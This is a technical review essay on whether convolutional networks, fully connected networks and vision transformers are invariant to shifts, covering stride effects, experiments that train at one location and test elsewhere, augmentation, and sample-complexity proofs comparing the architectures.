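In a residual network, some layers add their input to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Beebe and colleagues built a small one. Its first layer has filters that are 7 points wide and move two points at a time, and the next two layers have filters of width 3. Each output of the third layer can therefore depend on 15 neighbouring points of the signal, which is enough to cover a whole digit, since digits are at most 10 points wide.

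The filters in a dilated network skip points. This network has three layers, and each filter reads three points, skipping one point between each. Because the gap is the same in every layer, the window of input points behind each response grows by four points per layer, from 5 to 9 to 13. Beebe and colleagues write that the window grows exponentially, but that would require the gaps to widen with each layer. Each response uses only every second point in its window, so the network processes the even-numbered and odd-numbered points as two separate signals until the final averaging. This probably does little harm on MNIST-1D, because neighbouring points have similar values.

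The third design, a temporal convolutional network, normally uses dilated filters (filters with gaps between their inputs) that cover only the current and earlier points of a sequence. The layers Beebe and colleagues describe instead have ordinary filters of width 3, without gaps and with equal padding on both sides. In practice, the network is a deeper version of their residual network, with dropout (randomly switching off some units during training) to reduce overfitting.

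They trained the new models and the four original ones for 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, the temporal and dilated networks were ahead of the rest and close to or above the human score of 96%. After 2,000, both had near-perfect accuracy, and they were still the best two after 10,000. The residual network came third each time, ahead of the ordinary convolutional network and the GRU. Logistic regression and the fully connected network gained little after 2,000 steps, so stopping training too soon doesn't seem to explain the original gap between fully connected and convolutional networks.

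The size of the improvements is hard to judge because Beebe and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves on a graph and report no repeated runs, error bars or parameter counts. They describe the results as near-human in the abstract, but in their summary of the experiments they say the new networks consistently beat the human benchmark. With scores this close to 100%, such differences amount to a few dozen test signals, and the benchmark is based on one person's 20 mistakes.

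Their explanation is also open to doubt. They attribute the success of the temporal and dilated networks to an ability to relate distant points, but their temporal network has no dilated filters, and a digit covers at most a quarter of the line. Global average pooling might explain the gains equally well, if the ordinary convolutional network lacks it. Training the dilated network with and without the gaps in its filters, and with and without the final averaging, would help show which explanation is right.

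In their review of the earlier work, Beebe and colleagues also say that shuffling significantly reduced every model's accuracy, but in the original table logistic regression stayed at 32% and the fully connected network at 68%. The argument about moving the weights along with the points shows that the table is right. The mistake matters because the control is informative only when some models lose accuracy and others don't. If every model had lost accuracy, one would naturally have concluded that shuffling destroys information about the label. Beebe and colleagues give no shuffled scores for their three new networks, so it is unknown how much of the improvement depends on the layout.

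### What the comparison cannot separate

Replacing a fully connected network with a convolutional one introduces small windows and shared weights, but it usually also changes the number of parameters. For example, a fully connected layer from 40 points to 100 hidden units has 4,100 parameters, while a convolutional layer with 25 filters of width 5 has 150. A researcher may also have spent more time tuning one network than the other.

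The shuffled control partly addresses this, because the convolutional network has exactly as many parameters on the shuffled signals as on the original ones, so its size alone can't explain a drop of 38 points. Tuning is harder to rule out, because settings chosen for the original signals may suit the shuffled ones less well. Such choices can noticeably affect accuracy. When Greydanus and Kobak used a training procedure to design the nonlinear function inside a network for MNIST-1D, the network's accuracy was more than five points higher than with the usual functions. A gain of that size for the fully connected network would narrow the 26-point gap but leave most of it.

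Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The notebook *transformer mnist1d* trains a transformer, a network in which each position can draw on information from every other, and reaches 97.4% on the default test set. This is higher than the original convolutional network (94%) and the human, but it comes from a single run. The model has 458,634 parameters, nearly three times as many as there are numbers in the training set (4,000 × 40 = 160,000), and it trained for 200 passes through the data with dropout and other measures against overfitting. The improvement over 94% could come from the architecture, the size or the training procedure. This evidence is not enough to rank transformers above convolutional networks, or to treat 94% as the limit of what convolution can achieve. Greydanus and Kobak suggest that their network might match the human with more than 4,000 training examples.

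The shuffled control can't separate the effects of locality and weight sharing, because shuffling makes both useless. The GRU uses the same weights at every step but has no fixed window, since its stored values can carry information from any earlier point, and it still scores 91%. So shared weights may matter more than small windows, although a GRU also combines nearby points more easily than distant ones. A locally connected network would be a more direct test.

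## Whether convolutional networks recognise a pattern in a place where they never saw it

The convolutional network that scored 94% on MNIST-1D was trained on digits at almost every position and tested on digits from the same range of positions, so its score doesn't show whether it would recognise a digit at a position not used in training. In principle it could, because a convolution is equivariant to shifts and a maximum or average over all positions is invariant to them. But the output of most convolutional networks does depend on position, usually because of filters or pooling windows that skip positions, the borders of the image, or a final fully connected layer.

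### How a network of equivariant filters becomes sensitive to position

A filter's stride is the number of positions it moves between one response and the next. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, illustrate its effect with a signal of ten samples, numbered 0 to 9. All the samples are zero except for the rise (1, 2) from the earlier examples. The filter (1, 0, 1) adds each sample to the sample two places after it.

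| Rise starts at | Responses, stride 1 | Sum | Responses, stride 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 4 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Sample 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Sample 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 6 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

With a stride of 1, the responses move along with the rise and their sum stays at 6, so global average pooling gives the same result each time. With a stride of 2, shifting the rise by one sample changes the responses, and their average doubles from 0.5 to 1. Shifting it by two samples moves the original responses one place to the right, so the average returns to 0.5. Global pooling therefore cancels shifts by a multiple of the stride, but other shifts can still change the output.

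In two dimensions, a network with a total stride of *s* can produce *s*² versions of the output, and only one shift in *s*² is certain to be harmless. VGG16 and ResNet-50, two widely used image networks, reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7. Their total stride is therefore 32, and only one shift in 1,024 is certain to be harmless.

A network can even learn to rely on the stride. At stride 2, the responses to the fall (2, 1) add up to 4 if it starts at sample 4 and to 2 if it starts at sample 5, while the rise gives 2 and 4. Suppose a network sees only patterns that start at sample 4 and learns to answer "fall" when the sum is above 3. Away from the ends of the signal, it will classify every pattern correctly if it starts at an even sample and incorrectly if it starts at an odd one. At stride 1, both patterns give 6, so the sum can't distinguish them. The network therefore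 fits its training data only because of how the patterns line up with the stride.

Borders cause a different problem. If the rise in the table moves one step further, to sample 7, the sum at stride 1 drops from 6 to 4, because only one of the filter's two nonzero weights can still line up with the 2. Adding two zeros at each end of the signal would keep the sum at 6 everywhere. Networks with filters three samples wide usually add only one zero at each end, which keeps the output the same length as the input.

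The added zeros can also reveal where the border is. Suppose the first layer outputs 1 everywhere on an empty background, and the second layer adds up three neighbouring outputs. The result is 3 in the interior and 2 at the edge, where one of the three is a padding zero. Each further layer can carry this difference further inward. *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Myburgh, Mouton and Davel, 2021) cites work by Kayhan and van Gemert in which networks used such border effects quite far from the edge of the image.

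The final fully connected layer is probably the most serious obstacle, because a fully connected layer has to learn each position separately. If a pattern appeared only on the left during training, the filters may still detect it on the right, but the last layer has not learned to use their responses there.

### Training at one location and testing everywhere

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, resized each item to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it halfway up the left edge of a black 224-by-224-pixel canvas. Once a network classified at least 95% of the items correctly there, they tested it on the same items at random places across the canvas. Because the items were the same, errors had to come from the change of position, not from unfamiliar handwriting.

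The researchers chose where each item appeared, but took the items themselves from existing collections, including MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, handwritten Japanese characters and computer renderings of objects such as benches and bottles. They therefore could not control how an item's strokes varied or how much two classes resembled each other.

When trained from random weights, VGG16 and the older AlexNet did no better than guessing across the canvas on any of the five ten-class datasets. Accuracy was usually high at the trained location but fell quickly a short distance away. On the 26 handwritten letters of EMNIST, VGG16 got about 5% right, compared with 3.8% for guessing. Only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets without pretraining. Biscione and Bowers mention that this may be because each of its layers can use the outputs of all earlier ones. All these networks date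 from 2012 to 2017, so the scores are evidence about designs of that period.

Adding a global average pooling layer after VGG16's convolutions raised its accuracy across the canvas to 98%. ResNet-50 has such a layer as standard but still did badly, and its good and bad positions formed a checkerboard on the canvas. Biscione and Bowers could not explain the difference, though they suspected the stride. The reason may be that some of ResNet-50's filters are a single position wide and have a stride of 2, so they ignore three quarters of the grid. VGG16 takes the maximum of each two-by-two block before reducing the grid, so every response can affect the result.

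They also tried two published modifications to a version of VGG16. One blurs the responses before subsampling, and the other adds enough padding for every filter weight to reach every pixel. Both helped only slightly, which is unsurprising if the main problem was the fully connected layers at the end, since neither modification removes them.

### Learning invariance from items that move

Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were always more accurate across the canvas than the same networks trained from random weights. For VGG16 on the EMNIST letters, pretraining raised accuracy from 5% to 84%. ImageNet training normally includes random cropping, which shifts objects within the image, and Biscione and Bowers suspected that this was why the pretrained networks handled shifts better.

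In one experiment, VGG16 was pretrained on EMNIST letters scattered over the whole canvas instead of on ImageNet. It was then trained on MNIST digits at one location only, and it recognised 96.8% of the digits across the canvas. A network can therefore learn this kind of invariance without photographs.

The second round of training sometimes weakened what the networks had learned in the first. Four networks learned the rendered objects at all positions with at least 95% accuracy, then were trained again on the same objects at one location. Their average accuracy across the canvas fell to about 80%. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites the weights that supported an earlier skill.

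To find out whether the invariance had been there before the second round, they compared the networks' internal responses. Their measure uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of responses are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. If *T* is the average similarity between the same item at two locations, and *U* the average for different items at those locations, the invariance score is

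*I* = (*T* − *U*) / (1 − *U*).

Subtracting *U* matters because an untrained network may respond to every image in almost the same way. If *T* is 0.90 and *U* is 0.88, for example, the score is only 0.17. Before any training, the score was almost always below 0.2. After training on moving items, it averaged 0.83, even for datasets that the networks had never seen, and it fell again after training at one location. The networks had thus learned a general invariance and then partly lost it. Biscione and Bowers had found in *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) that, with VGG16, the similarity could drop back to the untrained level when the second dataset was complex.

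Further experiments with VGG16 and the EMNIST letters show how much movement the training data need.

| Where the letters appeared during training | Result at new positions |
|---|---|
| 18 letters, two in each of nine areas | Recognised only in their own area |
| All letters, with the upper-right quadrant left empty | Partly recognised in that quadrant, some letters perfectly |
| A to S outside the upper-right quadrant, T to Z inside it | A to S recognised only where they had appeared |
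| Some letters everywhere, the others only in the upper-right quadrant | The others never recognised elsewhere |

In the first case, the training letters covered the whole canvas, so the network's failure can't be due to parts of the canvas having been empty. The last result held even when 25 of the 26 letters appeared everywhere and only Z stayed in its quadrant. Position was a clue to the label, except where the quadrant was empty for every letter. A network can treat a Z-like shape on the left as some other letter without making any mistakes in training, so training doesn't correct this.

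Biscione and Bowers conclude that most convolutional networks are not translation-invariant by design but can learn to be, and that in certain cases the training data may matter more than the architecture. In their experiments, however, adding a global pooling layer to VGG16 achieved as much as pretraining did, which limits the second claim.

### Measuring sensitivity to shifts

Accuracy does not measure changes in a network's output that are too small to alter its answer. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced translation-sensitivity maps to measure them. He placed an MNIST digit in the middle of a 40 × 40 pixel frame and recorded the network's ten class scores. He then moved the digit by up to ten pixels in each direction, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions, and calculated the Euclidean distance between the original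 scores and the new ones. He divided this by the typical distance between the scores for images of different classes, so that results could be compared between networks. A value of 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the scores changed as much as they would for a different digit.

Kauderer-Abrams trained five small networks, with one or two convolutional layers and different amounts of pooling, separately on two sets of digits. One set contained 50,000 centred digits. The other contained four randomly shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits, which kept the number of images equal so that it could not explain any advantage. Every network trained on shifted digits was much less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred ones. Even a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive than one with two convolutional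 and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. Among the networks trained on centred digits, the number of layers made no consistent difference.

He concludes that augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) is the most important factor and architecture is secondary. But all five networks ended in a fully connected layer with 100 hidden units, and none used global pooling, so the experiment shows that the number of convolutional and pooling layers matters little when the last layers depend on position.

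Mouton and colleagues measured sensitivity using the cosine similarity between a network's outputs for the original and the shifted image. They tested networks with three convolutional layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), shifting the images by up to ten pixels. The table shows the average similarity for different total strides.

| Images and pooling | No stride | Total stride 4 | Total stride 8 |
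|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 2 windows | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, with blurring before subsampling | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 windows | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 windows | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Skipping positions made these networks less sensitive to shifts, provided that neighbouring responses were similar enough. This is compatible with the example of the rise because a stride has two effects when the image shifts. It changes the values of the responses, and it shortens the distance they move. After a total stride of 8, a shift of eight pixels moves the responses by only one place, so a fully connected layer receives almost the same list as before. Blurring or large pooling windows make the skipped responses similar to the ones that remain, so the values change less and the movement is still short. With global pooling, the movement doesn't matter, and only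 the change in values can affect the prediction. When Mouton and colleagues added global average pooling to their CIFAR-10 network and skipped no positions, no shift within the canvas changed any prediction.

Augmentation also had a large effect. When the MNIST networks trained on digits shifted by up to eight pixels, the lowest average similarity was 0.97. This agrees with Kauderer-Abrams, but the result with global pooling shows that an architecture can be completely invariant without any shifted training images.

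A low cosine similarity between a network's internal responses can mean that the responses have changed, or just that they have moved, as an equivariant layer's responses should. In the first two rows of the stride example, the responses at stride 1 are identical apart from their position, yet their similarity is only 0.6.

This affects the results of Myburgh and colleagues, who found much higher similarity after the last fully connected layer than after the last convolutional one. They conclude that the fully connected layers contribute most of the invariance. But the convolutional output has 750 numbers and the final output has ten, and they warn that similarity tends to be lower when more numbers are compared. The fully connected layers may well have learned to compensate for some shifts, but the comparison can't show how much of the invariance is due to them.

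### Architecture and augmentation on photographs

In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) compared a wider range of architectures. For training, she centred the 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photographs in a plain 48 × 48 pixel frame. She then tested each network with the photographs at all 17 × 17 = 289 positions in the frame. As in the one-location tests, only the placement of the images was synthetic.

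The convolutional networks were ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) and a version of ResNet-18 that blurs before subsampling. The other two, CaiT and ResMLP, first cut the image into patches. CaiT is a vision transformer, and ResMLP mixes information between patches through fully connected layers. The table gives each network's accuracy on centred photographs.

| Augmentation during training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with blurring | CaiT | ResMLP |
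|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.6% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| Mirror images and shifts of up to 4 pixels | 96.1% | 95.6% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Advanced, without shifts | 96.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Advanced, with shifts of up to 4 pixels | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

Without augmentation, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.9% in the centre to 81.8% at the worst position. For CaiT and ResMLP, the drop could be as large as 30 to 50%, and a shift of one or two pixels sometimes caused a steep drop. Using a different normalisation method that doesn't depend on averages stored during training limited ResNet-18's drop to about 3.5 points.

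The drop is far smaller than VGG16's collapse in the one-location test, but the two tests are hard to compare. ResNet-18 ends in global average pooling, and the photographs moved by at most eight pixels in each direction, so even in a corner they overlapped more than half of their original area. Biscione and Bowers moved items much further, usually to places that didn't overlap the trained location.

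Training with small shifts made the networks more robust to larger ones. When trained with mirror images and shifts of up to four pixels, the ResNet-18 with the different normalisation scored 96.0% in the centre and 95.6% at the worst position, eight pixels away in both directions. Shifts of a single pixel worked nearly as well for the convolutional networks. CaiT and ResMLP became similarly robust only with the full set of advanced augmentations, which also distorts, erases and blends images. Without the shifts, those augmentations raised CaiT's accuracy on centred photographs by more than 17 percentage points but made it little more robust to movement.

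Augmentation can therefore replace much, but not all, of what convolution provides. On a dataset of larger images, with test shifts of up to 16 pixels in each direction, the convolutional networks remained robust, while CaiT and ResMLP began to lose accuracy at the longer distances. Gunasekar tested only one main architecture of each type, so the results may not hold for every transformer.

### Newer tests on convolutional networks and vision transformers

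The effect of stride in the ten-sample example also appears in trained networks. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple network with global average pooling on shifted MNIST digits. With pooling windows two pixels wide, accuracy peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels and dropped in between. With windows three and four pixels wide, the peaks were three and four pixels apart, respectively.

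They also added global pooling to VGG16, by now an old design, and tested it on photographs from 160 ImageNet classes, shifted by up to 50 pixels. The original network lost nine percentage points of accuracy on average compared with centred images. A version with pooling at several depths lost five points, and one with pooling only at the end lost six. The abstract combines the five-point loss of the first version with the 66.4% accuracy of the second, but no single network achieved both, as the first version's accuracy was 63.6%. The researchers also claim that changing the architecture is better than augmentation alone, but their comparison on photographs includes no network with extra augmentation.

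Vision transformers lose equivariance in other ways. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, explain that cutting an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Many transformers also add a code for each patch's absolute position, so later layers receive a different input when the same patch moves.

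Michaeli and Soudry modified XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers, by removing the position codes and filtering the signal wherever the network reduces its resolution. They kept XCiT's form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from across the image, because it is already equivariant. The original model classified 82.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 70.9% correctly at all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels each way. The modified model scored 81.8% and 81.3% on the same measures, but took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

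In these tests, pixels pushed off one side of the image reappeared on the other. With more realistic shifts, which move part of the scene out of view, the modified model was still the most robust. A standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the models compared. These models had trained on ordinary photographs with objects in many places, and the shifts were only a few pixels, so the results don't show how a transformer would perform if it had seen every object at a single location.

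Transformers can also learn invariance from shifted data. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a mechanism that uses relative coordinates in models trained on shifted sets of 3D points. The attention layer computes a weighted average of the points, and the network subtracts this average from each point. If the weights add up to 1 and stay the same when the whole set moves, the average moves by the same amount as the points, so the subtraction cancels the shift.

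## How many examples each architecture needs: tasks simple enough for proof

A network without built-in shift invariance can often learn it from shifted examples, but it may need far more of them than a convolutional network does. A learner's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. Researchers can only estimate this number by experiment for photographs, but for a few generated tasks they can prove how it grows with input size, because a short formula fully describes how the data is generated.

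### What a fully connected network can imitate

A wide enough fully connected network can compute everything a convolutional network can. In the eight-sample example, seven hidden units with the same two weights in seven places computed the same outputs as one filter. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that a training algorithm could in principle reach such a solution by setting the unneeded weights to zero and keeping the others equal. With such an algorithm, the fully connected network would learn from as few examples as the convolutional one. Its disadvantage must therefore come from the architecture and the usual training algorithms together.

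The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference either. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained convolutional and fully-connected networks with two, four or six layers and a range of widths on CIFAR-10 photographs. The convolutional networks were clearly more accurate regardless of parameter count.

### The rotation argument

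Li and colleagues base their proofs on a symmetry of gradient descent, which is easiest to see in linear regression. Each step changes the weights *w* according to the errors on the training examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ:

*w* ← *w* − η Σᵢ (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ,

where η is the step size. Now apply the same rotation *U* to every input and to the starting weights. (Here a rotation is any linear change of the list of input values that preserves lengths and angles, so it is not the same as turning a picture.) Since *Uw*·*Ux*ᵢ = *w*·*x*ᵢ, every error is the same as before, and each update is the old update rotated by *U*. The weights therefore remain rotated copies of the original ones throughout training, and the prediction for a rotated test input equals the original prediction for the unrotated one.

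If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, all directions are equally likely, so the rotated start is as probable as the original. On average, gradient descent then does equally well on the original data and on any rotated version. The same argument applies to each hidden unit in the first layer of a fully connected network, however many layers follow. It also holds with momentum, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and changing step sizes.

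Most rotations destroy the layout of an image. Each new value mixes all the old ones, so a pattern that occupied two neighbouring samples spreads over the whole signal. A fully connected network trained in this way does just as well on the rotated signals, so it can't have a bias towards patterns in neighbouring samples. A convolutional network has that bias because its filters read neighbouring values.

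Li and colleagues first use a very easy task to show that this symmetry makes a learner need more examples. Each signal has *d* samples, all zero except for one, which is either 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. With *d* = 40 and 20 training examples, at least half of the positions are zero in every training signal. A test signal with its nonzero sample at one of those positions is perpendicular to every training signal, whether the sample is 1 or −1. A learner with the rotation symmetry cannot distinguish the two cases and is right only half the time on such signals, so its overall error is at least 25%. A convolutional network with one shared weight, followed by a sum over positions, can learn the task from a single example.

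### Comparing the energy of two halves

The main task in the paper uses inputs of 2*d* independent Gaussian numbers. The label depends on which half has more energy, meaning a larger sum of squares:

label = sign(*x*₁² + … + *x*_d² − *x*_{d+1}² − … − *x*_{2d}²).

Any learner with the rotation symmetry needs at least a constant times *d*² examples to reach some fixed small error. A suitable two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on *d*. It can square each value, add up the squares in each half and pass the two totals to its last layer, which has only two weights and a threshold to learn.

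The *d*² comes from the number of rotated versions of the task. A rotation can turn the difference of squares *x*₁² − *x*₂² into the product 2*uv*, where *u* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2. Similarly, rotations of the full task include every rule of the form "the sign of *a*·*Ub*", where *a* and *b* are the two halves of the input and *U* is any rotation of *d* values. Specifying *U* takes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 independent numbers, or 190 for an input of 40 values (*d* = 20). Each training label provides at most one bit, so the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to the number of independent numbers.

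A regression version of the task has a bound without unknown constants. The target is a weighted sum of the squared inputs, with weights that the learner has to find, and each training example gives the exact value of this sum instead of only its sign. With *d* inputs, a learner with the rotation symmetry needs at least

(1 − ε) *d*(*d* + 3)/2 − 1

examples if it is to learn every such rule with a squared error of at most a fraction ε of the average squared target. For 40 inputs and ε = 0.1 this is 773 examples. A convolutional network that squares each input first has only 40 weights left to fit, and 40 examples are enough. The fully connected network starts without the information that only squares matter, so products of different inputs are possible too, and there are 780 of those.

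Li and colleagues also tested a version of the energy task on 32 by 32 pixel colour images, using both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs. The label depends on whether the first colour channel has more energy than the second. They compared a three-layer convolutional network, with 10 channels in each hidden layer and global average pooling at the end, with a three-layer fully connected network that had 10,000 units in each hidden layer. The convolutional network consistently did better on both kinds of image. The theorem does not cover the result on photographs, because they are not Gaussian noise.

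The task has little to do with recognising objects, since it contains no local pattern and nothing that moves. In the proof, the convolutional network pools over exactly the two halves that the label compares, so part of its advantage comes from a layout chosen to match the label rule.

### Training with Adam

Adam, which Greydanus and Kobak used on MNIST-1D, does not have the rotation symmetry because it scales the update of each weight separately. Reordering the samples, as in the shuffled control, still makes no difference. Li and colleagues prove a weaker bound for learners with only this smaller symmetry.

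Their task resembles the eight-sample example. Each signal has *d* samples arranged in a circle, and two of them are 1. The label depends on whether those two are adjacent or have one sample between them. A learner with the reordering symmetry needs at least *d*/10 examples to reduce its error to 25%. A convolutional network needs fewer than nine examples to have a 99% chance of making no errors, whatever the length of the signal. With global pooling, one example of each kind is enough, and nine random examples will almost certainly include both.

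For signals of 1,000 samples, the fully connected network thus needs at least 100 examples. But for the 40-sample signals in MNIST-1D, the bound is only four examples, which is too low to explain the difference between the two networks on that dataset. Fully connected networks may need many more examples in practice than the bound requires.

### A signal that moves between patches

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier tasks of this kind, including the energy comparison, don't reflect how a local pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The paper's Dynamic Signal Distribution includes such a pattern. It also allows a separate bound for locally connected networks, which distinguishes the effect of locality from that of weight sharing. The shuffled control on MNIST-1D could not do this.

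Each input consists of *k* patches of *d* numbers. The program chooses a label *y*, either 1 or −1, and one of the patches, all with equal probability. It puts the signal *y* *w*\* in that patch, where *w*\* is a fixed list of *d* numbers with length 1 that the learner does not know. It then adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every number in every patch. With four patches of two numbers and *w*\* = (0.6, 0.8), an example with label −1 and the signal in the third patch is, before the noise,

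0, 0, 0, 0, −0.6, −0.8, 0, 0.

All three networks have *k* hidden units and add up their outputs. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum *z* and passes it through a soft threshold, which replaces *z* with 0 if it lies between −*b* and *b* and otherwise moves it towards zero by *b*. In the convolutional network, each unit takes its own patch as input, and all units share the same *d* weights. The locally connected network differs only in giving each unit separate weights, for a total of *kd*. In the fully connected network, each unit takes all *k* patches as input and has separate weights, for a total of *k*²*d*.

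Suppose the convolutional network's filter equals *w*\* and its responses to the four noisy patches are 0.2, −0.1, −0.9 and 0.3. With *b* = 0.5, the outputs are 0, 0, −0.4 and 0, so only the patch with the signal affects the sum, which has the correct sign.

### The bounds for the three networks

The table gives the bounds of Lahoti and colleagues without constants, logarithmic factors or the noise term σ², along with values for three sizes.

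| Patches and patch size | Convolutional: enough | Locally connected: needed, and enough | Fully connected: needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General case | *k* + *d* | *kd*, and *k*(*k* + *d*) | *k*²*d* |
| *k* = 10, *d* = 10 | 20 | 100, and 200 | 1,000 |
| *k* = 20, *d* = 10 | 30 | 200, and 600 | 4,000 |
| *k* = 10, *d* = 20 | 30 | 200, and 300 | 2,000 |

Most of these factors follow from a calculation about averages. The average of *n* noisy copies of a list of *d* numbers has a total squared error of *d*σ²/*n*, so keeping the error below a fixed level requires a number of copies proportional to σ²*d*. A network that could use the signal from every example in the same way would therefore need about σ²*d* examples.

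In a locally connected network, each unit can learn the signal only from examples where the signal appears in that unit's patch. Only one in *k* examples does this, so the network needs *k* times as many, or σ²*kd*. The same limit applies to a fully connected network, where each unit must also learn *kd* weights instead of *d* because the architecture doesn't specify the patch boundaries. This adds a second factor of *k* and gives σ²*k*²*d*.

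The proof for the fully connected network uses the rotation argument to make this precise. After a rotation, the *k* possible signals are perpendicular directions in a space of *kd* dimensions. Suppose *k* = *d* = 10, so the space has 100 dimensions, and a learner has already found nine of the ten directions. The last one can still lie anywhere in the remaining 91 dimensions, so knowing the other nine barely helps the learner find it.

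The extra *k* in the convolutional network's bound of *k* + *d*, which the calculation doesn't explain, comes from the training procedure that Lahoti and colleagues analyse. This procedure takes two gradient steps on separate halves of the data. At first the filter is close to zero and can't distinguish the signal patch from the rest, so the first step adds up all the patches, and with them *k* times as much noise. For *k* = *d* = 10, the cosine similarity between the filter and the signal after this step is about 0.4 (leaving out constants and logarithmic factors). That is enough for the soft threshold to remove the noise patches in the second step, which raises the similarity to at least 0.96. Lahoti and colleagues call the extra *k* an artefact of their analysis, but add that gradient descent may really need the extra examples.

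The table therefore shows how the requirements grow, not how many examples anyone should collect. For most of the bounds, the formal theorems assume that σ is at most about 1/√*k*, and all of them assume that *k* and *d* are large. With *k* = 10 and σ² = 0.1, including the noise term would divide every number in the second row by ten. The fully connected network's 1,000 examples would become 100, which is less than the minimum of 40*k*, or 400, that appears in the theorem itself. The theorems also measure the squared difference between the network's output and the label, so a network can classify an example correctly and still have a large error. (The informal statement of one theorem in the main text gives *k*²*d* for the locally connected network, but the proof outline below it, the formal theorem and the abstract all give *kd*.)

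### Testing the bounds by experiment

Lahoti and colleagues trained all three networks on 10 to 500 examples, each with 10 or 20 patches of 10 or 20 numbers. The locally connected network needed roughly 10 to 20 times as many examples as the convolutional one to reach a similar test error. For 20 patches of 20 numbers, the bounds, ignoring constants, give 40 examples for the convolutional network and 400 to 800 for the locally connected one, also 10 to 20 times as many. The agreement may be partly luck, since the omitted constants may differ between the two networks.

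A second experiment measured sample complexity directly, using binary search to find the smallest training set that brought the loss within 0.03 of the best achievable. With *d* fixed at 20 and *k* rising from 10 to 30, the number of examples the convolutional network needed grew in proportion to *k*, while the number the locally connected network needed grew at a rate between *k* and *k*². With *k* fixed at 20, both numbers grew in proportion to *d*. These results all match the bounds.

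Each point is an average of five repeats. For every training run, the researchers chose the step sizes that gave the lowest test error. Choosing them this way makes all the networks look slightly better than they would in practice, but probably has little effect on the comparison.

The fully connected network required too much computation to include in the second experiment. The researchers instead extrapolated its test-error curve from the first experiment and concluded that it would need orders of magnitude more examples than the locally connected network. The experiments support the benefit of weight sharing more strongly than that of locality, because the researchers did not measure the additional factor of *k* for the fully connected network.

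### Noise, not linear inseparability

A linear classifier can solve the Dynamic Signal Distribution, although its pattern moves. Take *w*\* as the weights for every patch and add everything up:

*s* = *w*\*·*x*⁽¹⁾ + *w*\*·*x*⁽²⁾ + … + *w*\*·*x*⁽ᵏ⁾,

where *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is patch *i*. The signal contributes *y* wherever it is, because *w*\* has length 1. The noise in each patch contributes a random number with variance σ², and the *k* contributions are independent. The score *s* therefore has mean *y* and variance *k*σ². With ten patches and σ = 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.32, and its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

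The proof that linear classifiers fail on moving patterns doesn't apply here, because this signal moves only by whole patches. Suppose each patch has two numbers and the signal is proportional to (1, −1). The weights 1, −1, 1, −1, … then give (1, −1) a positive score and (−1, 1) a negative score in every patch. If the signal could start in the middle of a patch, these weights would give its score the wrong sign. If it could also wrap around from the end of the line to the beginning, no weights would work at every position.

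Noise therefore makes the task hard. In the range of σ covered by the proof for the convolutional network, the linear score with the right weights would make almost no errors. The learner needs the examples to find those weights in noisy data.

With more noise, the final score becomes unreliable too, and a nonlinear network has an advantage even with perfect weights. For 100 patches and σ = 0.25, the standard deviation of the linear score is 2.5, so its sign is correct only 66% of the time. The sign of the single response with the largest absolute value would be correct about 94% of the time, because using one response leaves out most of the noise. The theorems don't cover this setting, but it shows why a soft threshold is useful.

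The choice between these datasets matters for researchers testing translation invariance. If a linear classifier fails on the Dynamic Signal Distribution, the cause would be noise or too few examples, but it fails on the rises and falls in the eight-sample example even without noise.

### Locality without weight sharing

In the task of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, the pattern stays in one place, so weight sharing offers no benefit. Each input is a row of *n* values, each 1 or −1, and the label depends on a group of about log *n* consecutive values. The learner has to learn where the group is and how it determines the label. The hardest label for the fully connected network is the product of the values in the group.

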